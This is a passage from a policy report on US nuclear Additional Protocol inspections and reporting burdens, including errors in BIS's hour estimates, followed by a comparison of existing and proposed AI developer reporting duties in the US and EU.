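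If the government can't provide access to a place, BIS can ask a neighbor to admit the inspectors instead. The neighbor has the same right to refuse.

### Visits at two hours' notice

The four hours a company has to consider a visit are too long when the treaty requires access at two hours' notice or less. In those cases, the Act lets the government enter without consent or a warrant, but only "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment". This wording gives the government no power it didn't already have under the Constitution, and it leaves the courts to decide when such an entry is lawful.

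The most relevant precedents concern "closely regulated" industries, whose owners have a reduced expectation of privacy. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed safety inspections of mines without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned an automobile junkyard, it set three conditions:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary to further that interest.
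- The law gives owners enough certainty about the inspections, and limits inspectors' discretion enough, to be an adequate substitute for a warrant.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to extend this exception to hotels and noted that it had recognized only four industries that qualify: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

The case for treating licensed nuclear plants as the fifth is strong, because their operators accept detailed federal supervision as a condition of doing business and the dangers are obvious. The case is much weaker for an ordinary factory that makes zirconium tubes, because the Regulations require little of it beyond an annual report and some recordkeeping.

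But the factory will probably never face the question, because the two-hour rule applies only when inspectors are already at a site, and such sites are rare in the United States. The 2020 edition of Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website run by Hiroshima Prefecture, listed only one American facility under IAEA safeguards, and it was used for storage.

A dispute could still arise over part of a site. Suppose the IAEA selected a licensed fuel plant, and its inspectors asked at two hours' notice to see a campus office building that had never held nuclear material. The operator could argue that close regulation of the plant doesn't reduce its privacy in the office. The government could answer that the operator knew the whole campus was open to visits. Neither the Act nor *Burger* settles this, so a cautious official would ask for consent even when the Act doesn't require it.

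### A firm that refuses twice

Two sections of the Act appear to contradict each other. Section 223 lets an owner withhold consent "for any reason or no reason", but Section 224 makes it unlawful to willfully refuse, delay or disrupt a visit. Violators face the fines and possible prison sentence described earlier.

They are best reconciled through the wording of section 224, which protects a visit "authorized by this subtitle". Under the normal procedure, a visit is authorized only once the owner has consented or a judge has issued a warrant. On this reading, an owner has a right to refuse until then and breaks the law only by refusing afterward. The Act doesn't spell this out, but if an earlier refusal were also illegal, the owner could go to prison for exercising the choice that section 223 grants. That would make section 223 pointless and conflict with *Camara*.

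Suppose the IAEA notifies the US government at 9 a.m. on Tuesday that it wants to visit the zirconium factory at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. BIS faxes its notice at 11 a.m., so the company has until 3 p.m. to respond. At 2 p.m. the manager refuses in writing. She gives no reason and doesn't need one. The refusal isn't an offense, and BIS can't fine the company for it.

The government now has 19 hours to obtain a warrant, most of them outside normal court hours. A judge signs it at 8 a.m. on Wednesday. The team brings it to the gate an hour later, and the manager refuses again. This second refusal is an offense if willful, and she would struggle to claim that she didn't know about the duty while holding a copy of the warrant. The possible fine then grows each day she keeps the gate closed, and a federal court can order the company to open it.

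If the judge hadn't signed the warrant by 9 a.m., the manager could have refused a second time without committing an offense. Camara refused three times, and the Supreme Court still protected him because the inspectors never had a warrant. The company would also keep its right to refuse at the next visit, because the government must give new notice and seek consent each time.

If the warrant lists only Building 4 and the inspectors want to enter Building 5, the manager can refuse, since nothing authorizes them to search it. Refusing is much riskier if she believes the warrant is invalid because the evidence for it was too weak. The safer course then is to object in writing, let the team in, and challenge the search later. This is an imperfect remedy for a company with secrets, because the inspectors may already have seen them by the time a court rules.

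The law is less clear when a company consents to a visit and then withdraws its consent partway through. Under ordinary Fourth Amendment law, a person can usually withdraw consent, and the government then needs a warrant to continue. The same should apply here. But a company that obstructs inspectors without withdrawing consent, for example by claiming to have lost the keys to a building, is disrupting an authorized visit, which section 224 also covers.

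There appears to be no reported court decision on a refusal under the Act, so this reading remains untested.

### What inspectors can't normally see

Congress put several kinds of business records off limits, with exceptions for data that the IAEA is most likely to need.

| Records normally off limits | Exception |
|---|---|
| Financial data | Production data |
| Sales and marketing data | Shipment data |
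| Research data | Data reported on Form AP-3 or AP-4 |
| Pricing, personnel and patent data | None listed |
| Data kept to comply with environmental or workplace-safety rules | None listed |

The exception for research comes from the Regulations rather than the Act. The Act also lets inspectors see any of these protected records if the Protocol requires it, and the Regulations let the host team leader open them to inspectors if that is appropriate and necessary for the purpose of the visit. The leader must first hear from the company and consult the rest of the team, but the company cannot veto the decision.

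The research exception could worry the university that tests centrifuge cylinders, because it reported the project on Form AP-3. On the natural reading, however, the exception gives inspectors access only to the data on the form, so the test results stay off limits.

This is less certain because another rule requires the university to be ready to show inspectors the material it used to prepare its report. If a researcher filled in the form from a laboratory notebook, the notebook is arguably supporting material, even though most of its pages contain protected research data. It would be safer to write a short project summary and prepare the report from that.

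A skilled visitor can learn a lot from looking at a machine, as well as from reading records. Managed access can help. At the zirconium factory, the host team could cover the machines that shape the tubes and let the inspectors count the finished tubes, since they are checking the quantity.

The start-up developing laser enrichment has a harder problem, because the activity it declares is itself the secret. The host team could hide the lasers' settings and the test results, but an inspector who knew the field might still learn something from the number of lasers or the size of the power supply. If hiding this information prevents the inspectors from answering their question, the host team must try to find another way to answer it.

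A company like this should plan before any inspector asks to come. It can request a "location-specific subsidiary arrangement", an agreement between the United States and the IAEA on how managed access will work at one place. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the company can help prepare for the negotiations and observe them as far as practicable. It keeps its right to refuse a visit. The main drawback is that negotiating the agreement draws attention to a place the IAEA might never have asked to see.

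Companies also have reason to worry that an American regulator on the host team could notice a leaking drum or an unguarded machine. The Act therefore bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Mine Safety and Health Administration from taking part in visits to private premises. It also requires the government to keep its own team as small as possible.

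The ban applies to people rather than information, and nothing in the Act forbids a Commerce official from telling a safety regulator about a serious hazard. But the ban makes it harder for regulators to use a nuclear visit as an inspection of their own, which probably makes companies more willing to consent.

### What remains exposed in Vienna

Section 231 of the Act exempts company reports from freedom-of-information requests, along with what officials learn during a visit. The Trade Secrets Act, a separate criminal law, punishes federal employees who disclose business secrets without legal authority.

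These American laws offer little protection once information reaches the IAEA. The company then depends mainly on Article 15 of the Protocol, which requires the IAEA to keep "a stringent regime" for protecting commercial and industrial secrets. The regime must include rules for handling confidential information, conditions in staff contracts, and procedures for breaches. The IAEA's Board of Governors approves the regime and reviews it periodically.

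A company has little recourse if IAEA staff harm it, since they generally have immunity from lawsuits over their official acts. The 1998 law on chemical weapons inspections allowed companies to sue the United States for wrongs that international inspectors commit during their work, but Congress didn't include such a right in the 2006 Act.

Restricted IAEA documents sometimes become public. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) is marked "For official use only", but a law blog has posted it online. This is weak evidence that company secrets would leak, because the report goes to many governments and mostly contains statistics about countries. The IAEA presumably guards inspectors' notes about a particular factory more closely.

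The best protection is to limit what leaves the premises. A general description, a rounded production figure and the answer to one question would be of little use to a competitor. The host team's control over documents, photographs and samples helps, but the government makes the decision. A company that objects to a photograph can only try to persuade the team leader.

### The visits that have taken place

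The United States hosted its first complementary access visits in 2010. They were also the first in any nuclear-weapon state, according to the United States' *Implementing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), a paper for a meeting of NPT members. The paper doesn't give the number of visits, their locations or their results, so it is unclear whether the inspectors visited any private companies or only government premises.

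As of 2020, the United States was the only nuclear-weapon state to have hosted such a visit, according to Hiroshima for Peace. The French and British protocols also allow visits, though Hiroshima for Peace describes their provisions as somewhat limited. The Chinese and Russian protocols do not provide for visits.

These visits are uncommon everywhere. The IAEA carried out 183 in 2018, up from 140 in 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. More than 130 countries had protocols by then, so the average was fewer than two visits per country that year.

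The IAEA has less reason to visit an American company than a similar company in, say, Japan, because it doesn't try to establish that all American nuclear material is in peaceful use. Its finding for 2024 on the five nuclear-weapon states covered only nuclear material in selected facilities. An American company's chance of a visit in any given year is therefore probably very small.

American officials and companies had some relevant experience before 2010. The Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory had hosted a mock visit to prepare for the Protocol (Joe and Hoiland, 2009, *Lessons Learned at the Idaho National Laboratory for the Entry into Force*). Under the older safeguards agreement, the IAEA had conducted almost 800 inspections at American nuclear facilities by 2013.

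Some of those inspections took place at commercial plants. *Impact of Selection of a Nuclear Facility in the United States* (Hanks, 2014) counts 13 NRC-licensed facilities that the IAEA selected and inspected between 1980 and 2005. They were six power reactors, five fuel plants and two projects that diluted highly enriched uranium. This shows that international inspectors can work in American commercial plants, but those plants handled nuclear material and already had federal inspectors. A university workshop or a small parts manufacturer would be much less used to such visits.

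Hanks, who worked at the NRC, advised plants to write procedures in advance for admitting inspectors and taking them through sensitive areas. He also noted that escorting inspectors could be difficult, because five or six might work on different tasks at once during an enrichment plant's annual inventory, and the NRC would have to accompany all of them. A complementary access visit would usually be simpler, but a company with only a day to prepare would benefit even more from having procedures ready.

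## What is reported in practice and what it costs

Because inspectors rarely visit, the burden on a company or university is mostly the time it takes to fill in a few forms each January. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in 2023 that this takes 920 hours a year nationwide. It counted 63 locations (37 under Commerce and 26 under the NRC) and 11 sites, and estimated that the two agencies spend $1,087,203 a year on the scheme.

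This appears to be the latest published estimate. The White House budget office has approved the forms about every three years since 2008, most recently after a request in December 2023, according to omb.report, which republishes the office's records. The next renewal is due around the end of 2026, but BIS does not seem to have published any figures for it yet.

The counts that BIS describes as actual filings for 2022 are probably from 2016. BIS's *Supporting Statement* from 2017 gives the same number of every form for 2016, and its *Supporting Statement* from 2020 gives the same numbers again for 2019. Mines open and close and research projects end, so all these numbers are very unlikely to have stayed the same by chance. BIS even wrote in 2020 that reports had increased in 2019, although none of its counts had changed. Staff probably copied the 2016 numbers into the later documents. The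 figures are still the best available guide to who reports.

### How BIS gets to 920 hours

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates the total time companies spend on reporting by multiplying the number of forms of each type by the average time it takes to complete one. The averages come from an informal survey taken before the scheme began, to which seven of nine companies replied. According to its 2008 *Supporting Statement*, BIS told the companies to include time for gathering information and for review by lawyers, accountants and managers.

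Each company estimated only the forms it expected to use, so some averages rest on very few answers. Only two companies gave a time for the research forms. One expected eight hours and the other four, so BIS uses six. For the locations under Commerce, the calculation looks like this:

| Form | Number filed | Minutes each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification (AP-1) | 14 | 22.8 | 5.3 |
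| Contacts (AP-2) | 37 | 48.6 | 30.0 |
| Research with government involvement (AP-3) | 30 | 360 | 180.0 |
| Research without government involvement (AP-4) | 1 | 360 | 6.0 |
| Manufacturing (AP-5) | 11 | 143 | 26.2 |
| Uranium mines (AP-6) | 16 | 74 | 19.7 |
| Continuation sheet (AP-16) | 6 | 22.8 | 2.3 |
| Total | 115 | | 269.5 |

Government-linked research accounts for 180 hours, two-thirds of Commerce's total, but that figure is based on two companies' guesses. The total would fall to about 208 hours if research forms took four hours each, and rise to about 332 if they took eight.

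The work is modest for a single organization. The zirconium company would file Forms AP-1, AP-2 and AP-5, which together take about three and a half hours at these averages. One company in the survey expected the same three forms to take 45 minutes. The university with the centrifuge project would need a little over seven hours for its research report.

The 37 locations sent only 14 certification forms, which suggests that some organizations report for several locations, as a company with five mines might. The number of organizations that report to Commerce may therefore be well below 37.

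The table has no row for Form AP-17, the No Changes Report. BIS may have counted these reports as continuation sheets, given the mix-up between the two forms in the Regulations. If BIS left them out, more organizations report than the table shows.

The NRC's 26 locations account for another 120.7 hours. They filed 20 forms on plants that concentrate ore, nine on government-linked research, five on stocks of impure uranium or thorium, and two on manufacturing.

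### A mistake in the hours for sites

BIS attributes the remaining 530 hours to the 11 sites, but this figure is much too high. Most of it comes from 74 forms describing buildings, which BIS's table counts at 360 minutes each. Two companies estimated that one of these forms takes 180 and 132 minutes respectively, an average of 156.

The cause seems to be a copying error. The column of average times for sites matches the column for locations row by row, although the forms are listed in a different order. The third form is for research in the locations list but for buildings in the sites list, so each building form gets the six hours meant for research. The same mistake gives the manufacturing form for sites 74 minutes instead of 143.

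There is also a separate error in the row for contact forms. Eleven forms at 48.6 minutes each should take 534.6 minutes, but the table has 3,293.4. This table shows the effect of correcting all three rows:

| Form for sites | Number filed | Hours in BIS's table | Corrected hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | 11 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Contacts | 11 | 54.9 | 8.9 |
| Buildings | 74 | 444.0 | 192.4 |
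| Research with government involvement | 3 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Manufacturing | 4 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| Impure uranium or thorium | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Continuation sheet | 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Total | 108 | about 530 | about 237 |

The 2008 survey supports the lower time for buildings. One large company expected to need 195 hours for at least 75 building forms, or at most 156 minutes per form.

With these corrections, the national total falls from 920 hours to about 627. The same errors appear in the 2017, 2020 and 2023 documents, and BIS received no public comments on any of the three estimates. An overestimate of this size does no harm to companies, but it suggests that nobody has examined these figures closely for years.

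It is also unclear why 11 sites would report, because a list from 2020 shows only one American facility under IAEA safeguards. BIS may be including plants that the IAEA selected in the past, since it already counted ten such sites in 2008.

### Why official notices give much higher numbers

BIS also publishes short notices inviting comments on its estimates, and these give far more respondents. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023), published in August, estimates 500 respondents. A December 2023 notice with the same title estimates 549. Both estimate a total of 920 hours.

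Neither notice explains its number. The 500 is probably an old round figure that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has kept reusing, because it also appears in BIS's *Proposed Information Collection; Comment Request; Additional Protocol Report Forms* (2014). The 2014 and August 2023 notices also both put the annual cost to the public at $5,400, but the full 2023 estimate is only $674, for storing records.

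The origin of 549 is less clear. It might be a count of forms rather than organizations, but the forms in the 2023 estimate add up to only 308. The same estimate uses a different number of respondents, 100, to calculate the cost of storage.

In its 2008 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the number of respondents as 156 in one place and 129 in another. It expected 129 locations and sites to report, and also expected to send 25 compliance reviews and host two visits a year. These add up to 156, so BIS apparently counted an organization again if it received a review or a visit.

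The figure of 74 locations and sites is the most useful of these numbers because it comes from counting particular forms. The number of companies may be lower, since one company can have several locations.

The Defense Department's estimate for its contract clause has changed even more. In 2008, the department expected 300 contractors a year to notify it that they had to report under the Protocol, with each notification taking one hour. By 2024 it expected only ten contractors a year, according to the Defense Acquisition Regulations System's *Information Collection Requirement; Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS)* (2024). The department gave no reason for the change.

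The most likely reason is that the first number was a poor guess. BIS expected only 129 locations and sites to report, so it is unlikely that 300 contractors would have had reports to tell the department about. The department may have been counting all contracts containing the clause, most of which would never lead to a notification. Ten is more plausible, though it could also be a round guess.

### What the estimate leaves out

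The estimate covers only the time spent on reports that organizations send. It leaves out the work of organizations that check the rules and conclude that they have nothing to report.

The time organizations spend deciding that they have no report to file could easily exceed the official total of about 627 hours for everyone who files. If 500 companies and university departments each spent two hours a year on that decision, they would spend 1,000 hours. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the real figure could be much lower, because many organizations that ought to check have probably never heard of the rules.

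BIS's estimate only partly includes the cost of legal advice. The surveyed companies were supposed to count the time their lawyers spent reviewing the forms, but BIS has no separate figure for bills from outside law firms. The only expense it adds to the hours is the $674 for storing records. A small company could spend more than that on a single letter from a law firm about whether its graphite was reportable.

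Visits by inspectors are left out, although BIS included them in 2008. That year, it expected two visits a year to locations under the Commerce Department, each taking an average of 576.33 hours and costing $16,035. BIS had no experience of nuclear visits to private companies, so it took these averages from eleven chemical plants that had hosted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

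If that figure is roughly right, preparing for and hosting one visit takes nearly as much work as all the reports filed nationwide in a year. A visit to a small workshop might take far less time than a chemical inspection, but the start-up with secret laser equipment might need weeks to work out what to cover. The 2023 estimate also leaves out compliance reviews, but these matter much less, since BIS expected in 2008 that each one would take a company 1.7 hours.

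Averages do not show how unevenly these costs fall. In its proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security divided the total expected cost among 129 organizations and got $1,079 each per year. It concluded that the rule would not have a significant economic impact on small businesses. That conclusion is reasonable for a typical company, but a company that hosted a visit would bear the whole $16,035 itself.

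BIS also valued a company's time at the salary of a federal employee plus 20 percent for overhead, or $44.64 an hour. That rate may be fair for the person filling in the form, but it is low for the lawyer who checks it.

Companies that handle nuclear material have much larger duties under other safeguards rules. The NRC estimates that ten organizations spend 3,234 hours a year on its separate collection of safeguards information, according to *US-IAEA Nuclear Safeguards Paper Trail Extended* (2025). That is about 323 hours each, while the corrected estimate for the Protocol averages eight or nine hours per location or site. Keeping accounts of nuclear material is presumably much more work than describing an activity once a year.

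### The government spends more than the companies

The government's estimated cost of $1,087,203 has three parts:

- $137,318 for one full-time NRC employee
- $149,885 for two half-time Commerce employees
- $800,000 for system maintenance and support

Even if companies' time were worth $100 an hour, the full 920 hours would cost them only $92,000. The government therefore spends more than ten times as much on handling the reports as companies spend on writing them. It pays about $14,700 for each location or site that reports.

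The true cost to the government is higher because the estimate leaves out the time the Defense and Energy Departments spend on their reviews.

Nearly three-quarters of the estimated cost, $800,000, is for the computer system. BIS doesn't break down this figure, which has stayed the same since at least 2017. Some of it presumably pays for the national database rather than the reporting website, which companies still can't use.

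In 2017, BIS estimated that the website would cost another $1,725,000 to develop, mostly for software engineers. BIS had started on such a system by 2008 but stopped for lack of money. In 2020, BIS expected to open the website by the end of that year, but it missed that date.

Most of these costs would barely change if twice as many companies reported, because even a small reporting scheme needs a secure database, trained staff and a review by several agencies.

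### What industry said

Industry showed little concern about the paperwork. In November 2002, the government asked companies how the Protocol would affect them, and only two organizations replied. One was the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, which did not foresee "significant burdens on industry". It expected uranium producers to add a little information to a survey they already completed.

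The institute expected research to be affected most because, as far as it knew, the government had never compiled information on this work. BIS's later estimates support this, with research forms accounting for more than half of the hours at locations.

The other reply came from USEC, a company that enriched uranium. USEC said it could not yet estimate the cost of compliance, or judge whether the Protocol would endanger its business secrets or classified nuclear information, because Congress had not passed an implementing law and the agencies had not written their rules. Consultations held this early may therefore produce few useful numbers.

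The only respondent to the draft rules in July 2008 was also more worried about disclosing confidential information than about the hours reporting would take. It objected to the export reports. It also complained that, for visits, the draft had no clear standard for what counts as confidential business information, did not specify who decides, and gave no guidance on how managed access would work in practice.

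BIS answered that the owner or operator initially decides what is confidential. It said that managed access measures would depend on the circumstances at each location, and that a location doesn't need a plan before it receives notice of a visit. Sites, however, must have a plan at all times.

The respondent's own site came under the NRC, and BIS told the respondent to ask the NRC for guidance. So no company or university that identified itself as mainly subject to the draft rules commented on them. Those subject to the rules may have been content with them, but many may not have known about them.

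### Are reports missing?

Sixty-three locations is a small number for a country with a large nuclear industry and hundreds of research universities. The industry that does this kind of work may be small, the rules may be narrow, or some organizations may not be reporting.

The best evidence on whether companies are ignoring the reporting rules comes from a mandatory survey the Commerce Department carried out before the Regulations took effect. Of the 166 respondents, 119 said they were doing work that might be reportable or had done so in the previous five years. This makes it unlikely that hundreds of known nuclear companies are failing to comply.

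Some of the surveyed organizations had already finished their work, and others were doing work that might not have been reportable, so the gap between 119 and 63 doesn't mean that 56 locations have failed to report. Reporting also ends when a project finishes or a mine closes for good, so the number reporting can fall without anyone breaking the rules.

The department built the survey's mailing list from a contractor's study of the Protocol's costs, a government report on the uranium industry, and a national laboratory's survey of fuel-cycle research. A company missing from all three would probably not have received the questionnaire, so the survey gives little information about the organizations most likely to be overlooked, such as a general engineering firm that makes one unusual part.

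The low numbers for mines and factories are believable. Few companies make centrifuge parts or reactor-grade zirconium tubes, and the manufacturing list has only 15 activities. Mines are also hard to hide. The Mine Safety and Health Administration collects the name, address and status of mines every quarter, so BIS could compare those records with its 16 mine reports in an afternoon.

Research is harder to judge. Only one organization sent Commerce a form on private research, and the NRC's locations and sites sent none. These numbers are low partly because the list of reportable topics is shorter for private research.

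Still, missed reports seem most likely in private research, since a small start-up may not have a lawyer who knows about the Protocol. If the count dates from 2016, it also doesn't cover companies founded since then.

BIS could test how complete the reports are by comparing them with grant records, patents and published papers. Suppose it found 20 federally funded projects that clearly had to report, and 15 had done so. That would suggest about three-quarters of such projects report. If each of the 30 government-linked research forms covered one project, the total number of government-linked projects that had to report would be around 40.

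This method would probably make the reports look more complete than they are. A project with a federal grant is easier for BIS to find, and its managers are more used to government paperwork. Privately funded projects would need a separate check, perhaps based on patents for enrichment equipment.

Compliance reviews would be another good test if BIS sent some to organizations that had never reported. If it chose 25 likely candidates and none owed a report, it could be more confident that it wasn't missing many. If five owed one, it would have good reason to repeat the mandatory survey with a better mailing list.

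BIS may already do some of this, but there is no public sign of it. BIS does not plan to publish the information it collects, so outside researchers can't make the comparison themselves. It could still publish the results of its checks without naming any company, along with an updated count of the forms it receives each year.

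## Existing duties on AI developers to report to governments

BIS, which collects the nuclear reports, has also tried to collect regular reports from AI developers. It published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024 but never put it into force. California and the European Union now have reporting duties in effect, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027. Congress has several bills before it but has passed none.

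### What BIS proposed in 2024

A training run, the process in which an AI model learns from data, would have triggered a report if it used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). Acquiring or building a computing cluster would also have triggered a report if the cluster had a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and its machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second.

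A cluster right at the reporting threshold would need about 11.6 days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for a reportable training run. Real clusters run well below their maximum speed, and at 40 percent the same run would take 29 days. BIS would therefore have learned from the cluster reports who could carry out a reportable training run within about a month, whether or not they planned one.

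Companies would have emailed BIS every quarter, listing what they planned for the next six months. For example, a developer planning to start a large training run in September would have had to include it in the notice due on 15 April. BIS would then have sent questions. The developer would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. BIS could have learned about a model before training began, whereas a nuclear research project can take more than 16 months to appear in the national declaration.

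A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

The questions would have gone much further than the nuclear forms, which don't ask whether an experiment worked. BIS had to ask about:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company guarded them
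- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, and what the company did about them
- anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security

BIS was interested in tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

BIS estimated that all this would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The range starts at zero because, as BIS noted, the training threshold was then higher than "all or virtually all models in use". With 15 companies, the total comes to about 333 hours each, roughly 40 times the corrected average for a nuclear location or site. That would still be a trivial burden for a company that can afford a training run above the threshold.

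Some commenters objected to the thresholds from the start, including Omaar (2024), who opposed using computing power to decide who must report in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*.

### An old defense law and a short-lived order

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the government to collect these reports using its authority under the Defense Production Act. This 1950 law helps the government make sure American industry can supply the military. Section 705 lets the president demand reports from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the law, including for studies of what American industry can do for national defense.

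BIS had already used this power once for AI, on 26 January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing the most capable models. The proposed rule would have made this reporting a standing duty and extended it to companies BIS hadn't identified.

To fit the law, BIS had to present AI safety as a matter of defense supply. It argued that the military and its suppliers would need AI models, so the government had to know whether companies were making enough of them and whether the models were reliable and secure. It added that the defense industry had to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons.

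This argument is reasonable for a survey of the industry, but less convincing for a permanent duty to hand over safety tests of commercial chatbots, most of which will never have anything to do with weapons. But the words "in his discretion" are very broad, and Congress defined national defense to include homeland security. No court had to decide the question, because the rule never took effect.

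President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, about four months after BIS proposed its reporting rule. Three days later, he ordered agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024, and there is no sign that BIS ever issued a final version. The nuclear Regulations went from draft to final rule in just over three months, so BIS might have been able to finish before the revocation. A final rule would have been harder to remove, since an agency normally has to propose a repeal and take comments on it.

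The AI proposal relied on a statute, the Defense Production Act, and revoking the order did not change that Act. A later president could use the same section to send AI companies another survey. But the Act only allows the president to ask for this information, while the nuclear Act requires the president to have reporting rules issued and enforced. A president who lost interest in the nuclear rules would still have to carry out the law or persuade Congress to repeal it.

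A statute written for the purpose also settles matters such as penalties and duration, for which BIS would have had to rely on defense law. BIS's proposal set no penalty. Under the Defense Production Act, willfully ignoring a demand for information carries at most a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, which is milder than the nuclear penalties. The power in section 705 is also temporary. When BIS published its proposal, that power was due to expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

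### California's SB 53

California passed the first American law of this kind, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

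Much of the law concerns what companies must publish, such as a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. According to the National Law Review, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident would kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion.

One of the two duties to report to the state requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This is the closest requirement now in force in the United States to a regular declaration by AI companies, but the summary gives only the company's own view of its risks and doesn't list training runs or computing clusters.

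Frontier developers of any size must also report "critical safety incidents", such as the theft of a model's weights that leads to injury. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The California attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as noted in Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, but only from large developers. The law requires a start-up with a frontier model and modest revenue to report incidents but sets no fine if it doesn't.

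California's legislature also kept control of who is covered. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the California State Assembly, the final changes removed that power and also dropped models below the compute threshold. Instead, the Department of Technology recommends updates every year, starting in 2027. Under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. This gives companies more certainty than a definition an agency can change, but only the legislature can correct a threshold that turns out to be wrong.

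Much still depends on how California applies the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) advises the state on questions such as which companies to cover and how to sort through incident reports. It says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state has announced further steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

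### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in early 2026. The amendments brought the act close to the California law, with the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test.

The main difference between New York's law and California's is that New York requires a developer to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. The reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must also file a statement with that office every two years that includes who owns them. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

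Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer with customers nationwide may therefore have to report the same incident to three states on different deadlines.

### Notification in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing well ahead, the deadline can fall before training is complete.

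The notice must show that the model meets the threshold. The provider can submit arguments with it that the model isn't dangerous despite its size, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. Providers of models in this category must assess and reduce the models' risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

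This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the AI Act, mainly those on high-risk uses such as hiring, but not this duty.

The law applies to American companies that put their models on the European market. It is weaker on models that a company builds and uses only internally, which California's quarterly summaries are meant to cover.

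| | BIS proposal (never in force) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Any US person or organization | Frontier developers; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market |
| Trigger | Training run above 10^26 operations, or cluster above 10^20 per second | Model above 10^26 operations | Model above 10^26 operations | Model above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
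| How often | Every quarter | Risk summary about every three months; incidents within 15 days or 24 hours | Incidents within 72 hours; ownership statement every two years | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold; serious incidents without undue delay |
| To whom | BIS | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Confidentiality | Secret unless the president finds that secrecy harms national defense | Reports exempt from public-records requests | Developers may redact what they publish | Officials must protect trade secrets; the Commission publishes a list of models |
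| Maximum penalty | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Where the information goes

None of these duties provides information for a declaration to another country or an international body, as nuclear reporting does. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, but its law does not provide for sending them abroad. The BIS proposal was based on the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosure unless the president decides that keeping the information secret would harm national defense. Sharing it with, say, the British government would probably have required that decision.

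The EU's rules come closest to the Additional Protocol, because the Commission serves 27 countries. But companies notify the Commission directly, so if an American developer crosses the threshold for notification, the US government has no opportunity to combine reports or remove anything sensitive first.

### Bills in Congress

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Several would require some form of reporting. One House bill from June would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties on certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). Senators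 were also discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

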